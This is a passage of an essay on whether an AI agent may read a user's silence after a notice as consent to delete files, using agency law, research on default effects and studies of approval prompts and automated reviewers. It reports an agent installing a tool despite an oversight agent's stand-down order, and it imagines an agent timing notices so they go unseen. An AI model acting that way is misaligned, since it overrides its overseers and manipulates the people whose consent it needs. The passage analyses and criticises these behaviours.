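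Courts that apply this rule ask questions much like those in the arithmetic above, starting with whether the principal knew. In *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937), Justice Butler of the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered the case of an insurance agent, John Holman. Holman had told a company that it was covered against theft by a new employee from the day it applied. Within about a week, the employee disappeared with a company car and the money he had collected. The insurer had not authorized Holman to start this cover himself, but Holman said he had been doing so for ten years without complaint.

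The court held that nobody can acquiesce in something they don't know about, and found almost no evidence that the insurer's general agent had known. The general agent had heard of one such case, but it involved another insurer and came after the theft. Butler thought this fell far short of a series. An AI agent that has quietly deleted two hundred old folders would be in Holman's position unless the manager had some way of noticing.

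The earlier acts must also be frequent enough, and close enough together, to show a pattern. In *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), Justice Drew of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered the case of a man who had placed mortgage loans for a lender and collected the interest for about twelve years. The lender agreed that "in some cases" he had also collected repayments of the loans themselves. The court pointed out that this could mean two occasions ten years apart, and refused to infer any general authority to collect them.

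A third question is whether the new act resembles the old ones. In *Hot Stuff, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphic Corporation, Inc.* (1995), Benny Turner had often charged small printing jobs for a restaurant to its owner's account at a print shop. In August 1992 he ordered $23,000 worth of programmes for a music festival, and the shop billed the same account. The Arkansas Court of Appeals upheld the trial judge's finding that he had authority to do this. Judge Robbins disagreed on that point, because Turner's earlier charges had averaged about $20 and had all been for the restaurant.

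Robbins's reasoning suits an AI agent better than the majority's. The manager's silence about three empty folders would support deleting a fourth empty one, but it is very weak evidence that the agent may delete a folder with three hundred files in it.

Robbins still thought the restaurant's owner had to pay, because it had ratified the charge afterwards. Its chief executive found out about the charge the night before the festival. He kept the programmes to sell there, and did not complain to the print shop until about ten days after the event.

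Silence can therefore ratify an act, but only if the principal knows the facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company was not bound by its agent's breach of a federal law on telephone calls, because it neither knew of the breach nor had information that should have led it to investigate. By contrast, the Supreme Court of California held that a bank was bound by payments it had known about for more than a year before questioning them.

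DeMott, who led the drafting of the Third Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that even principals who learn of an unauthorised act have not shown consent if they merely say nothing. She looks for something more, such as earlier dealings that gave the silence a meaning, or the principal's keeping the benefit of the act. According to a comment in that Restatement, quoted by the court in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, silence can show consent when a reasonable person would have spoken up to prevent others from drawing the wrong conclusion. The fourth view begins with a similar question.

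These decisions need to be read with some care, because courts are often deciding who should bear a loss after an outsider, such as a print shop or a borrower, has relied on the representative. DeMott explains that the law of ratification balances the principal's consent against fairness to such outsiders. A court may hold silent principals to a deal partly because they were better placed to prevent the confusion. When an agent deletes a folder on the manager's own drive, no outsider has relied on her silence, so that reason for holding her to the deletion does not apply.

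### An agent that judges its own permission

The most serious worry about the fourth view is that it relies on the agent's own estimates of how likely the manager is to object, how much harm a mistake would do and whether she has seen the notice. An agent biased towards finishing its task needs to skew only one of these estimates to conclude that it has permission.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) records an incident of this kind. An agent had been presenting a tool as the solution to a technical problem, and the researcher in charge said "continué", which in that researcher's usage means "keep talking". The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started in the same turn, even though a second agent with an oversight role had told it to stand down and that order was still in force. The researcher's reply could be read as a mild endorsement,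 but the agent settled the ambiguity in its own favour without waiting to find out whether it was right.

An agent might also time its notice to avoid an objection. If it wants to delete the folder, it can send the notice at six on a Friday evening and record an hour without objections. An agent that calculates honestly gains nothing from this, because when nobody sees the notice, the chance that the manager would object to the deletion stays at 10%. An agent that shares her interests does better if she is at her desk. With a possible loss of 50, raising the chance that she sees the question from 30% to 95% raises the value of asking from 5.5 to 8.75, even if the agent treats silence as permission. Notices that cluster at times when people are away are therefore a sign that something is wrong with the agent or its schedule.

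A dishonest representative who controls what the principal hears can do great harm, as a Canadian fraud shows. Studniberg's *Revisiting the Self-Authorizing Agent* describes a clerk named Cook at Canadian Laboratory Supplies. Starting in 1962, Cook ordered platinum in his employer's name for a customer he had invented, then sold it back to the supplier, Engelhard, as scrap and kept the money. When Engelhard asked the employer about these transactions, staff referred the question to Cook. He suggested that Engelhard write to the company's controller, then intercepted the letter and answered it himself. The fraud went on until Engelhard had paid him more than $800,000.

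The courts did not let Cook create his own authority. The Supreme Court of Canada's majority held the employer responsible only from October 1966, when its own staff had sent Engelhard's question to Cook. According to Studniberg, representatives traditionally cannot bind a principal through their own claims about what they may do. Under the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, a representative seeking consent to disloyal conduct must not only disclose it but also act in good faith and deal fairly in obtaining the consent. A notice timed so that the manager would miss it would fail that test.

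Defenders of the fourth view can reply that the agent need not supply the numbers. The mail system can show whether the manager opened the message, ordinary software can calculate from the log how often she answers, and the manager or the developer can decide in advance how bad each kind of mistake would be. The agent then has little room to skew the numbers. But this also makes the view less appealing, because once someone has rated a mistaken permanent deletion as very bad, the agent will nearly always have to wait for a yes, and a plain rule requiring one would be easier to check.

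### A prediction of consent is not consent

The other main objection is that confidence that someone would give permission does not amount to having it, and this would apply even if the agent's estimates were perfect. A colleague who is 98% sure that the manager would lend him her car does not have her permission to take it. Simmons's account of consent has the same implication.

A defender can accept this and still hold that the agent was right to act. A neighbour with a spare key who sees water running under the door goes in and turns off the tap, without pretending that the owner gave permission that morning. On this view, the agent should record that it acted after receiving no answer, and give its reasons. It must not record that the manager approved. She is then free to complain, and the people who set up the agent answer for the decision.

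The remaining disagreement is about how much it matters who decides. A defender of weighing can count being bypassed as a harm to the manager and include it in U. But a large enough benefit can outweigh that harm, and on the strict view no benefit to her gives the agent the right to dispose of the folder.

In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants could give a standing answer, "always share" or "never share", or they could answer for one occasion and ask the assistant to check with them next time. On average they chose "always" for about 34% of requests and "never" for about 11%. For the remaining 55% or so, they wanted the assistant to ask again, even though many had just said yes. Some may have distrusted an assistant they had never used, and might trust it more after a month. Wu and colleagues tested their predictor only on the standing answers, so its accuracy figures leave out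 the one-time answers. A program could have predicted many of those correctly and still have gone against the participants' request to be asked again.

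## What leaving a default in place shows about a person's wishes

Deemed consent and the weighing of silence both depend on people objecting when they disagree. If the manager wants to keep "Old projects" but lets the deadline pass, she loses the folder under a deemed consent rule, and an agent that weighs her silence misreads it. The arithmetic for the fourth view used an assumed response rate of 80 or 90% among objectors who saw a notice. Defenders of the strict view doubt that anyone can count on such a rate.

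Researchers can test the assumption that people act whenever they disagree by changing what happens to those who do nothing, while leaving their options the same. If the assumption holds, changing the default changes who has to act, but everyone still ends up with what they wanted. If more people end up with an option because it is the default, some people must be accepting whichever option is the default. Researchers call this increase the default effect.

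### Pensions and organ donors

The best-known evidence from a workplace comes from a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined its pension plan only if they signed up (opt-in). After that, the firm enrolled new employees at 3% of salary unless they declined (opt-out). *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who arrived before and after the change. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018), using data from the same firm, put participation at 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. Employees were not randomly assigned, but the two groups were similar in the characteristics the firm recorded.

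The default also influenced how much people saved. Madrian and Shea found that many automatically enrolled employees kept both the 3% rate and the firm's choice of fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Employees who stayed at 3% received only half of the available matching money, because the firm added 50 cents to every dollar they contributed, up to 6% of salary. Many of them may have wanted a pension without having any view on the rate. Similarly, a manager who doesn't object to "archive everything unopened for three years" may want an archive without having thought about the three years.

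Some of a default's effect wears off, and a person who leaves one alone this month may still reject it later. James Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimated from nine American pension plans that automatic enrolment raises saving in the long run by only about 0.6% of income. Employees often leave before the employer's contributions fully belong to them, and many withdraw their savings when they go. Where a plan also raised contributions each year by default, only 40% of the employees concerned went along with the first increase.

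In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran a cleaner experiment, on organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine having just moved to a new state. They told some that residents were not donors by default and others that residents were, and each person could confirm or change that status with a click. A third group had to choose with no default. Under opt-in, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% of those who had to choose.

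Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four with opt-in rules, between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting donors, while in the opt-out countries the figure ranged from 86% to almost 100%. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, had sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, but its consent rate didn't change. In an American poll they cite, 85% of people approved of organ donation but only 28% had signed a donor card, so under an opt-in rule many people who approve of donation don't say so.

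Popular accounts of the country comparison drew more from it than it can support. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, responds to one that says people leave the box unticked because the decision matters a great deal to them, not because they don't care. A count of unticked boxes can't show which explanation is right, or which people have no settled wish. When Virginia required residents to answer the organ donation question, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

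### How large the effect usually is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points on average. In a study with that result, at least 27 of every 100 people would have accepted whichever option was the default.

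The results vary widely around that average. Ten of the comparisons showed no statistically significant effect, and in two the default reduced uptake. Defaults had more influence on purchases and apparently less on environmental decisions. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold weaker preferences about what they buy.

Averages like these may be too high, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The debate over this is about nudges, which include defaults and other techniques that steer people's choices without removing any options. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 200 studies. Its corrected version gives an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. In the version first published, the average for defaults alone was 0.62.

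In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a statistical correction for missing studies, which lowered the overall average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For techniques that change how options are arranged, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence for these techniques undecided and did not estimate defaults separately. A second team also corrected the overall average to roughly zero, but advised against expecting large and consistent effects except from defaults.

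Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, reports on a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. After correction, the average effect of nudges was again indistinguishable from zero. But Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the 2022 reanalyses found near-zero averages because both models assume that the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the observed estimates are positive, this assumption implies that researchers left many backfiring nudges unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges had very little effect and a few had a large one.

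The evidence of a real effect is better for defaults in particular. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, the literature lacked some of the larger effects, though they warn that such checks are less reliable when results differ this much. A 2023 analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, put the default effect at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with a range of 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults clearly can change people's choices a lot, but these averages can't show how much a default would affect one office manager's decision about old folders.

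### Why people leave a default alone

Someone may keep a default because objecting is too much trouble, because they haven't got round to deciding, because they take it as advice, or because they judge the alternatives against it. An agent would learn something different from their silence in each case.

The most obvious reason people leave a default in place is the trouble of changing it, and governments sometimes add to that trouble. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Silence under the later rule shows only that a person did not object strongly enough to visit a notary. Silence should be stronger evidence of a person's wishes when objecting is easy, but physical effort can't be the whole explanation for it. Johnson and Goldstein's participants needed only a single click to change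 the default, and the default still moved the result by 40 points. Deciding also takes effort, even when replying is easy.

People also leave defaults in place because they put off deciding. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Joshua Blumenstock, Michael Callen and Tarek Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees of an Afghan phone company to savings accounts with different defaults. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% top-up from the employer would have. Further interventions with these employees suggested that the default had this effect mainly because people put the decision off and found it hard to think through what different savings rates would mean for them. If someone is still putting off a decision, an agent cannot infer from their silence what they will decide.

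People appear to rely on defaults more when they are rushed. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White, Jiang and Albarracín ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Short decision times increased the default's advantage, which was trivial or absent when people had longer. This gives some support to long objection windows, but a manager may spend only four seconds on the notice even if the agent gives her a whole day to object.

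People can also take a default as a recommendation. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein showed in 2006 that this inference is often reasonable. In their experiments, people who favoured organ donation were more likely to make it the default when they imagined setting the policy, and people who saw that default tended to infer that the policymaker favoured donation. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a later study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

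Researchers disagree about how much of the insurance firm employees' behaviour came from treating the default as investment advice. Madrian and Shea thought this was part of the reason. Goldin and Reck point out that employees who had not been automatically enrolled did not move their contributions to 3%, which they might have done if they had taken that rate as the firm's advice to everyone.

If the manager stays silent because she takes the agent's notice as advice, her silence shows that she trusts the agent. She sees that it proposes to delete the folder, assumes it has checked the contents, and doesn't object. The agent may then count her silence as support for its proposal, but it has learned nothing new about the folder, because her confidence came from the proposal itself. Two people in an office can make the same mistake when each assumes the other has read the contract.

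The last cause is that people compare other options with the one they already have, and give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain. Isaac Dinner and colleagues tested this in 2011 with a choice between two types of light bulb. Participants wrote down their thoughts as they decided, and these tended to favour whichever bulb was already installed in the scenario. Silence of this kind can express a real preference, because the person has compared the options and likes the default better. But they might have preferred the other option if it had been the default.

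Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger effort, implied advice and the sense of already having the option. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher on implied advice or on the sense of already having the option. Effort made no detectable difference, but the ratings were rough and few studies deliberately varied effort, so this does not show that effort is unimportant outside the laboratory.

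*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether anyone told them about the nudge. People who go along with a default may therefore be more likely than people in general to have wanted it, which would make their silence some evidence of their wishes.

### Separating the people who chose from the people who followed

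Goldin and Reck describe a way to count how many people in a study actually chose. They call people consistent if they would end up with the same option under either default. Each participant usually faces only one default, so researchers can't tell from a single observation whether that person is consistent. But they can count the consistent people from the totals under each default, if nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the default suggests.

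Under Johnson and Goldstein's opt-in rule, 42% of participants signed up as donors, so they would also have been donors under opt-out. Under the opt-out rule, 18% refused, and they would not have signed up under opt-in either. Therefore 60% of participants would have made the same choice under either rule, and 70% of that group (42 in 60) preferred to donate. The remaining 40% of participants would have followed whichever default applied.

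| Out of 100 people | If the default is not donating | If the default is donating |
|---|---|---|
| 42 would donate under either rule | Sign up | Stay silent |
| 18 would refuse under either rule | Stay silent | Opt out |
| 40 follow the default | Stay silent | Stay silent |

Under opt-out, 82 people say nothing and become donors. Under opt-in, 40 of them would also have said nothing and would not have become donors. An official with only the list of silent donors could not tell which 40 these were.

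The calculation needs four assumptions. The default must not change which option people prefer. The groups facing each default must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. People who choose the same way under both defaults must want what they choose, which would not hold if, say, some participants refused under either rule only because they disliked thinking about death. Finally, there must be no contrarians who sign up only when the default is not to donate. The method would count half of any contrarians as firm donors and half as firm refusers, which would pull the 70% towards 50%. The true share of consistent people who favour donation would then be at least 70%, and at least 40 of the 82 would be default-followers.

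None of this shows what the 40 followers wanted. The 70% figure may not apply to them, because Goldin and Reck warn that people who follow defaults often have different preferences from people who don't. If the 79% in the group that had to choose reflects what people in general wanted, then 79 in every hundred favoured donation. The consistent donors account for 42 of those, so 37 of the 40 followers would also have favoured it.

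Deemed consent does fairly well on these figures. Of the 82 people who stayed silent under opt-out, 79 would have wanted to donate. Of the 21 who did not want to, 18 (86%) said so, which is about the rate used in the arithmetic for weighing silence. Reading silence as refusal under opt-in would have been much less accurate, since 37 of the 58 people who stayed silent wanted to be donors. The direction in which silence misleads depends on what most people want and on whether people must act to agree or to refuse.

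This result supports only cautious conclusions. About fifty people answered each version of the question, so the percentages are imprecise. If 69% had chosen donation when required to choose, instead of 79%, the estimate for the followers would drop from 37 in 40 to 27 in 40. The study also had conditions that an agent will rarely have when it sends a notice to a busy manager, since everyone saw the question, objecting took one click, and the choice was hypothetical.

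Silence was a less reliable sign of people's wishes in the pension data, which come from a real decision. By the same method, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted to enrol. Goldin and Reck estimated that 70.9% of the default-followers also preferred enrolment, assuming that they resembled consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race. The estimate fell to 56.1% under a model in which employees with more at stake are more likely to act. Across the whole workforce, these estimates imply that 25 to 31% would have preferred to stay out of the plan. Only 14.1% did stay out under the opt-out rule, so roughly half of the people who disagreed with the default did not opt out.

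Some employees had a good reason to disagree with being enrolled in the retirement plan by default. Goldin and Reck found that employees who were likely to leave within two years disproportionately preferred not to participate, and the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years. The default suited a typical employee but left these employees worse off.

If managers objected at that rate, the case for acting on silence would be much weaker. In the earlier example of a well-read notice, the chance that a silent manager objected was 1.6%. If only half of the objectors who saw the notice replied, instead of 90%, that chance would rise to 5.5%. The largest loss the agent should risk would fall from about 620 to about 171, so the agent should not go ahead with the deletion if it could cause a loss of 200.

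### What families make of a missing objection

When someone dies without recording a decision about organ donation, other people have to interpret the silence, and they often give it less weight than the law does. Under the "soft" opt-out laws in Wales and England, the law treats most adults as having agreed to donation unless they recorded an objection. But specialist nurses still talk to the family, and donation rarely goes ahead if the relatives refuse.

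This is one reason opt-out laws increase registered consent much more than they increase donation. Johnson and Goldstein found a gap of nearly 60 percentage points in consent between opt-in and opt-out countries. When they compared donations from 1991 to 2001, controlling for transplant facilities, education and religion, the opt-out default raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%. They listed families' objections and doctors' reluctance to rely on a default among the reasons a consenting person might not become a donor. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of presumed consent policies, likewise treats the default as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover organs.

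Relatives learn little about a man's wishes from the fact that he never opted out of organ donation. He may have supported it, or he may never have heard that the law had changed. If he signed the register, they know that he considered the question at least once and answered it.

American figures suggest how much a recorded yes can matter. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite data on medically suitable potential donors in New England from 2010 to 2012. Hospitals recovered organs more often when the person had registered, by 33 to 44 percentage points after brain death and 32 to 40 points after cardiac death. These differences don't isolate how families interpret silence. Registration is itself legal authorisation in the United States, so the family's decision matters mainly when the person hadn't registered. People who register may also come from families that look favourably on donation. Finally,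 the data compare a yes with silence under an opt-in rule, and silence under an opt-out rule might persuade relatives somewhat more.

The manager's colleagues could face a similar problem while she is away. Suppose they find that "Old projects" is gone and check the agent's log. If it contains her message saying "yes, delete it", they can assume she had some reason and stop searching. If it shows only that she did not object within an hour, they will probably ring her.

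### From forms to agents

Research on defaults applies most directly to an agent's settings. The ticked box marked "Remove files unopened for three years" is an ordinary opt-out default, and the manager sees it once, probably while hurrying to finish the set-up. The same is true of a permission mode that a product selects for its users. Most users have kept the mode, but that is little evidence of how many would have switched it on themselves.

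A notice with a deadline is also a default, since something happens if the manager does nothing. But the agent writes the notice, so it controls much of what leads people to accept a default. It can describe the deletion as routine, which sounds like advice, or leave her to open three hundred files before she can form a view. Pension plan designers can do similar things, but they do not usually write a new form for each employee.

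The studies carry over less well to repeated decisions. Most of the defaults in them concern a single decision, which researchers compare across large groups. A manager may deal with the same agent every day for a year. She can learn that it acts when a deadline passes, and the agent can learn that she always answers before lunch. Repetition might make her silence more informative, or it might lead her to ignore the notices.

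Participants in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment also gave hypothetical answers, to a question they had certainly seen. A manager with a live contract in the folder has far more reason to object than someone imagining a move to another state, provided she knows the contract is there. If she never sees the notice, the agent can infer even less from her silence than from a participant's. The default effect therefore doesn't justify applying the same discount to every silence, or ignoring the possibility that silence doesn't reflect a person's wishes.

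An experiment with working agents could settle much of this. Suppose two hundred offices use the same agent for three months, and it proposes moving old folders to an archive from which anyone can restore them. For each folder, the software randomly tells the manager either that the agent will archive it on Friday unless she objects or that the agent will leave it alone unless she approves. The software also records whether she opened the message. At the end, each manager reviews the contents of a sample of the folders and says what she would have wanted.

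The researchers could also vary how easy it is to decide. Half of the notices might list the important files and offer one-tap replies, while the other half give only the folder's name. Goldin and Reck call this kind of variation a decision quality instrument, because it changes how many people decide for themselves without changing what they want. They give an example with invented figures, in which customers decide whether a company may use their data. At first, 40% agree under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, so 75% are consistent, meaning they choose the same option under either default. Just over half of those favour sharing. When the decision is easier, 45% agree under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, so 95% are consistent.

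Making the decision easier turned 20% of all customers from default-followers into people who choose, but consistent support for sharing rose only from 40% to 45% of all customers. So just a quarter of the former followers wanted to share their data, compared with most of the customers who had been choosing all along. An estimate based only on those original choosers would have overstated the followers' support for sharing.

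In the office experiment, the most useful evidence would come from the managers who opened their notices. If about the same share of their folders were archived under either wording, and the managers later endorsed the results, an agent would have good grounds for reading silence after an opened notice as agreement to archiving. If the share differed by close to the 27 points in the meta-analysis, at least a quarter of the outcomes would have depended on which notice the software happened to pick.

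## What asking costs, and what an explicit yes is worth

The strict view requires an affirmative instruction because a silent person may object or may never have seen the question. But someone who clicks "Allow" without reading is in much the same position. If people approve whatever an agent puts in front of them, requiring an explicit yes may protect them little more than accepting silence would, and it takes up more of their time.

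### How often people say yes

In August 2026, Anthropic published usage figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most Claude Code subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic had earlier put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%.

Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that the computer runs directly). Nearly half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice can do almost anything.

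A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated reviewer called Auto-review that takes the user's place much as auto mode does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet it refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent went too far. Researchers can find out how carefully people review requests only by giving them one they ought to refuse.

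### One dangerous command among the ordinary ones

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

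Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode let through. Another 110 got past both. Adding human reviewers like these to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Tiredness may explain the fall, but not why five in six testers approved the command near the start. Some may not have understood it, and others may have trusted the agent or reasoned that nothing in a test environment could hurt them.

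That last possibility is the study's main weakness. None of the testers was working on their own project, and a developer who sees a command aimed at her own database has far more reason to stop. But people who know someone is evaluating them might be more careful than usual. Anthropic was also studying its own product, which it has a commercial reason to favour. The company reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more finished code changes. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

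Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users had their own work at stake, but they also chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may be doing different work from those who use auto mode.

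### Why people stop reading

OpenAI's reasons for building Auto-review are similar. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has to ask before it acts outside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

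They argue that hundreds of interruptions make people less safe. Frustrated users switch to an unrestricted mode, write rules that allow every command beginning with "python", or approve commands they don't understand. A product that requires approval 720 times may leave its users with less control than one that requires it three times.

OpenAI sells the remedy it recommends, but independent research has found the same habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorted 290 reports about agents and users' files. Of these, 80 involve people who had let the agent approve everything, and 31 involve prompts that did not tell the user enough. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

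In surveys, many developers say they approve agents' requests without close review. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully check the code an agent writes, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice approved actions without close review more often than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

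Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, by Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), also reports evidence of habituation from brain imaging. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), attention partly recovers after a break, and changing a warning's appearance slows the decline.

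Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking for consent to every decision an agent makes would fail as cookie banners did, by teaching people to click through. The comparison is a little unfair to permission prompts, because some clicks on cookie banners result from bad design rather than boredom. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that many websites use deceptive wording and visual cues to steer visitors towards the permissive option.

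Making too many requests at once may do more damage than repeating the same request over a long period. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined both effects using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The study was observational, and clinicians ignore a reminder by default, whereas a developer has to click something. Still, it suggests that cutting uninformative requests would do more good than redesigning them.

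### The price of a question

A clarifying question usually takes more thought than a permission prompt. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) lists four burdens that an agent should count: the delay while the task waits, the agent's own search for the answer, the interruption, and the time the person spends replying. Delay matters more for urgent tasks, such as moving the rest of the database. The interruption is a burden even if the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question.

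*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) offers another model, in which the value of a session is R − λA. R is the reward for doing the task well, A is the burden on the user's attention, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of A. A depends on the number of questions, and is higher when they are demanding or poorly justified. Because λ can differ between users, two people with the same task could reasonably want different numbers of questions from the same agent.

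An agent that asks more questions gets more work done, but each question helps less. *LHAW* (2026) gave a Claude model 300 tasks and told it that the user was either sitting beside it ready to answer, available, or a busy executive. The agent passed the most checkpoints, 64.9%, when told the user was beside it, but it also gained the least from each question.

The timing of questions also matters. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked a client all their questions before writing any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first and 7 only when they were spread out, compared with 29 and 3 for the other model. Asking early is probably also easier for the client, who can answer everything in one sitting. But an agent can't ask about "Old projects" until it knows the folder exists. It could first read through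 the whole drive without changing anything, then send the manager a single list of questions before moving any files.

Agents are still poor at choosing which questions to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they rely on the model's own judgment, while an earlier method that looks for disagreement among several draft programs asks many needless ones. Telling an agent to ask less could therefore cut useful questions as well as needless ones.

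Developers seem to want their agents to check with them. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to stop when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to stop before changing critical or security-sensitive code. But 63% already rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, even though 83% said agents reduced their workload.

### Plans, commands and the worth of a yes

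Users rejected 3% of prompts but 39% of plans, which suggests that people think about a rare question concerning the whole task and approve the hundredth prompt about a command without much thought. Part of the gap must have other causes. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean "change the third step". Plans also give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, observes that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things users see, while most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Asking less often might therefore not help if users can't understand the prompt.

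A yes to a plan has its own limits, because the agent may later depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on clearer and less frequent prompts. People with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, and spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

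Participants in Yan's study did far better than Anthropic's testers, though not necessarily because of the wording. More than a third of the actions in the study were out of bounds, so participants had frequent reminders to pay attention. Not every approval was a mistake, either. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they liked the idea.

A second group of 35 people wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They had marked 56 of these actions "never" before the session, but approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, but "ask" still gave them less protection than it seemed to offer.

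These rates can be compared with the earlier calculation about silence, in which one manager in ten would object to a deletion. The table uses the catch rates from the two experiments for illustration, and assumes that people who want the deletion never refuse it.

| What the agent has received | Objectors who speak up | Chance that the deletion is unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, at the testers' rate after fifty prompts | 5% | 9.5% |
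| A yes, at the testers' overall rate | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| Silence after a poorly read notice | 24% | 7.8% |
| A yes, at the rate in Yan's study | 59.6% | 4.3% |
| Silence after a well-read notice | 85.5% | 1.6% |

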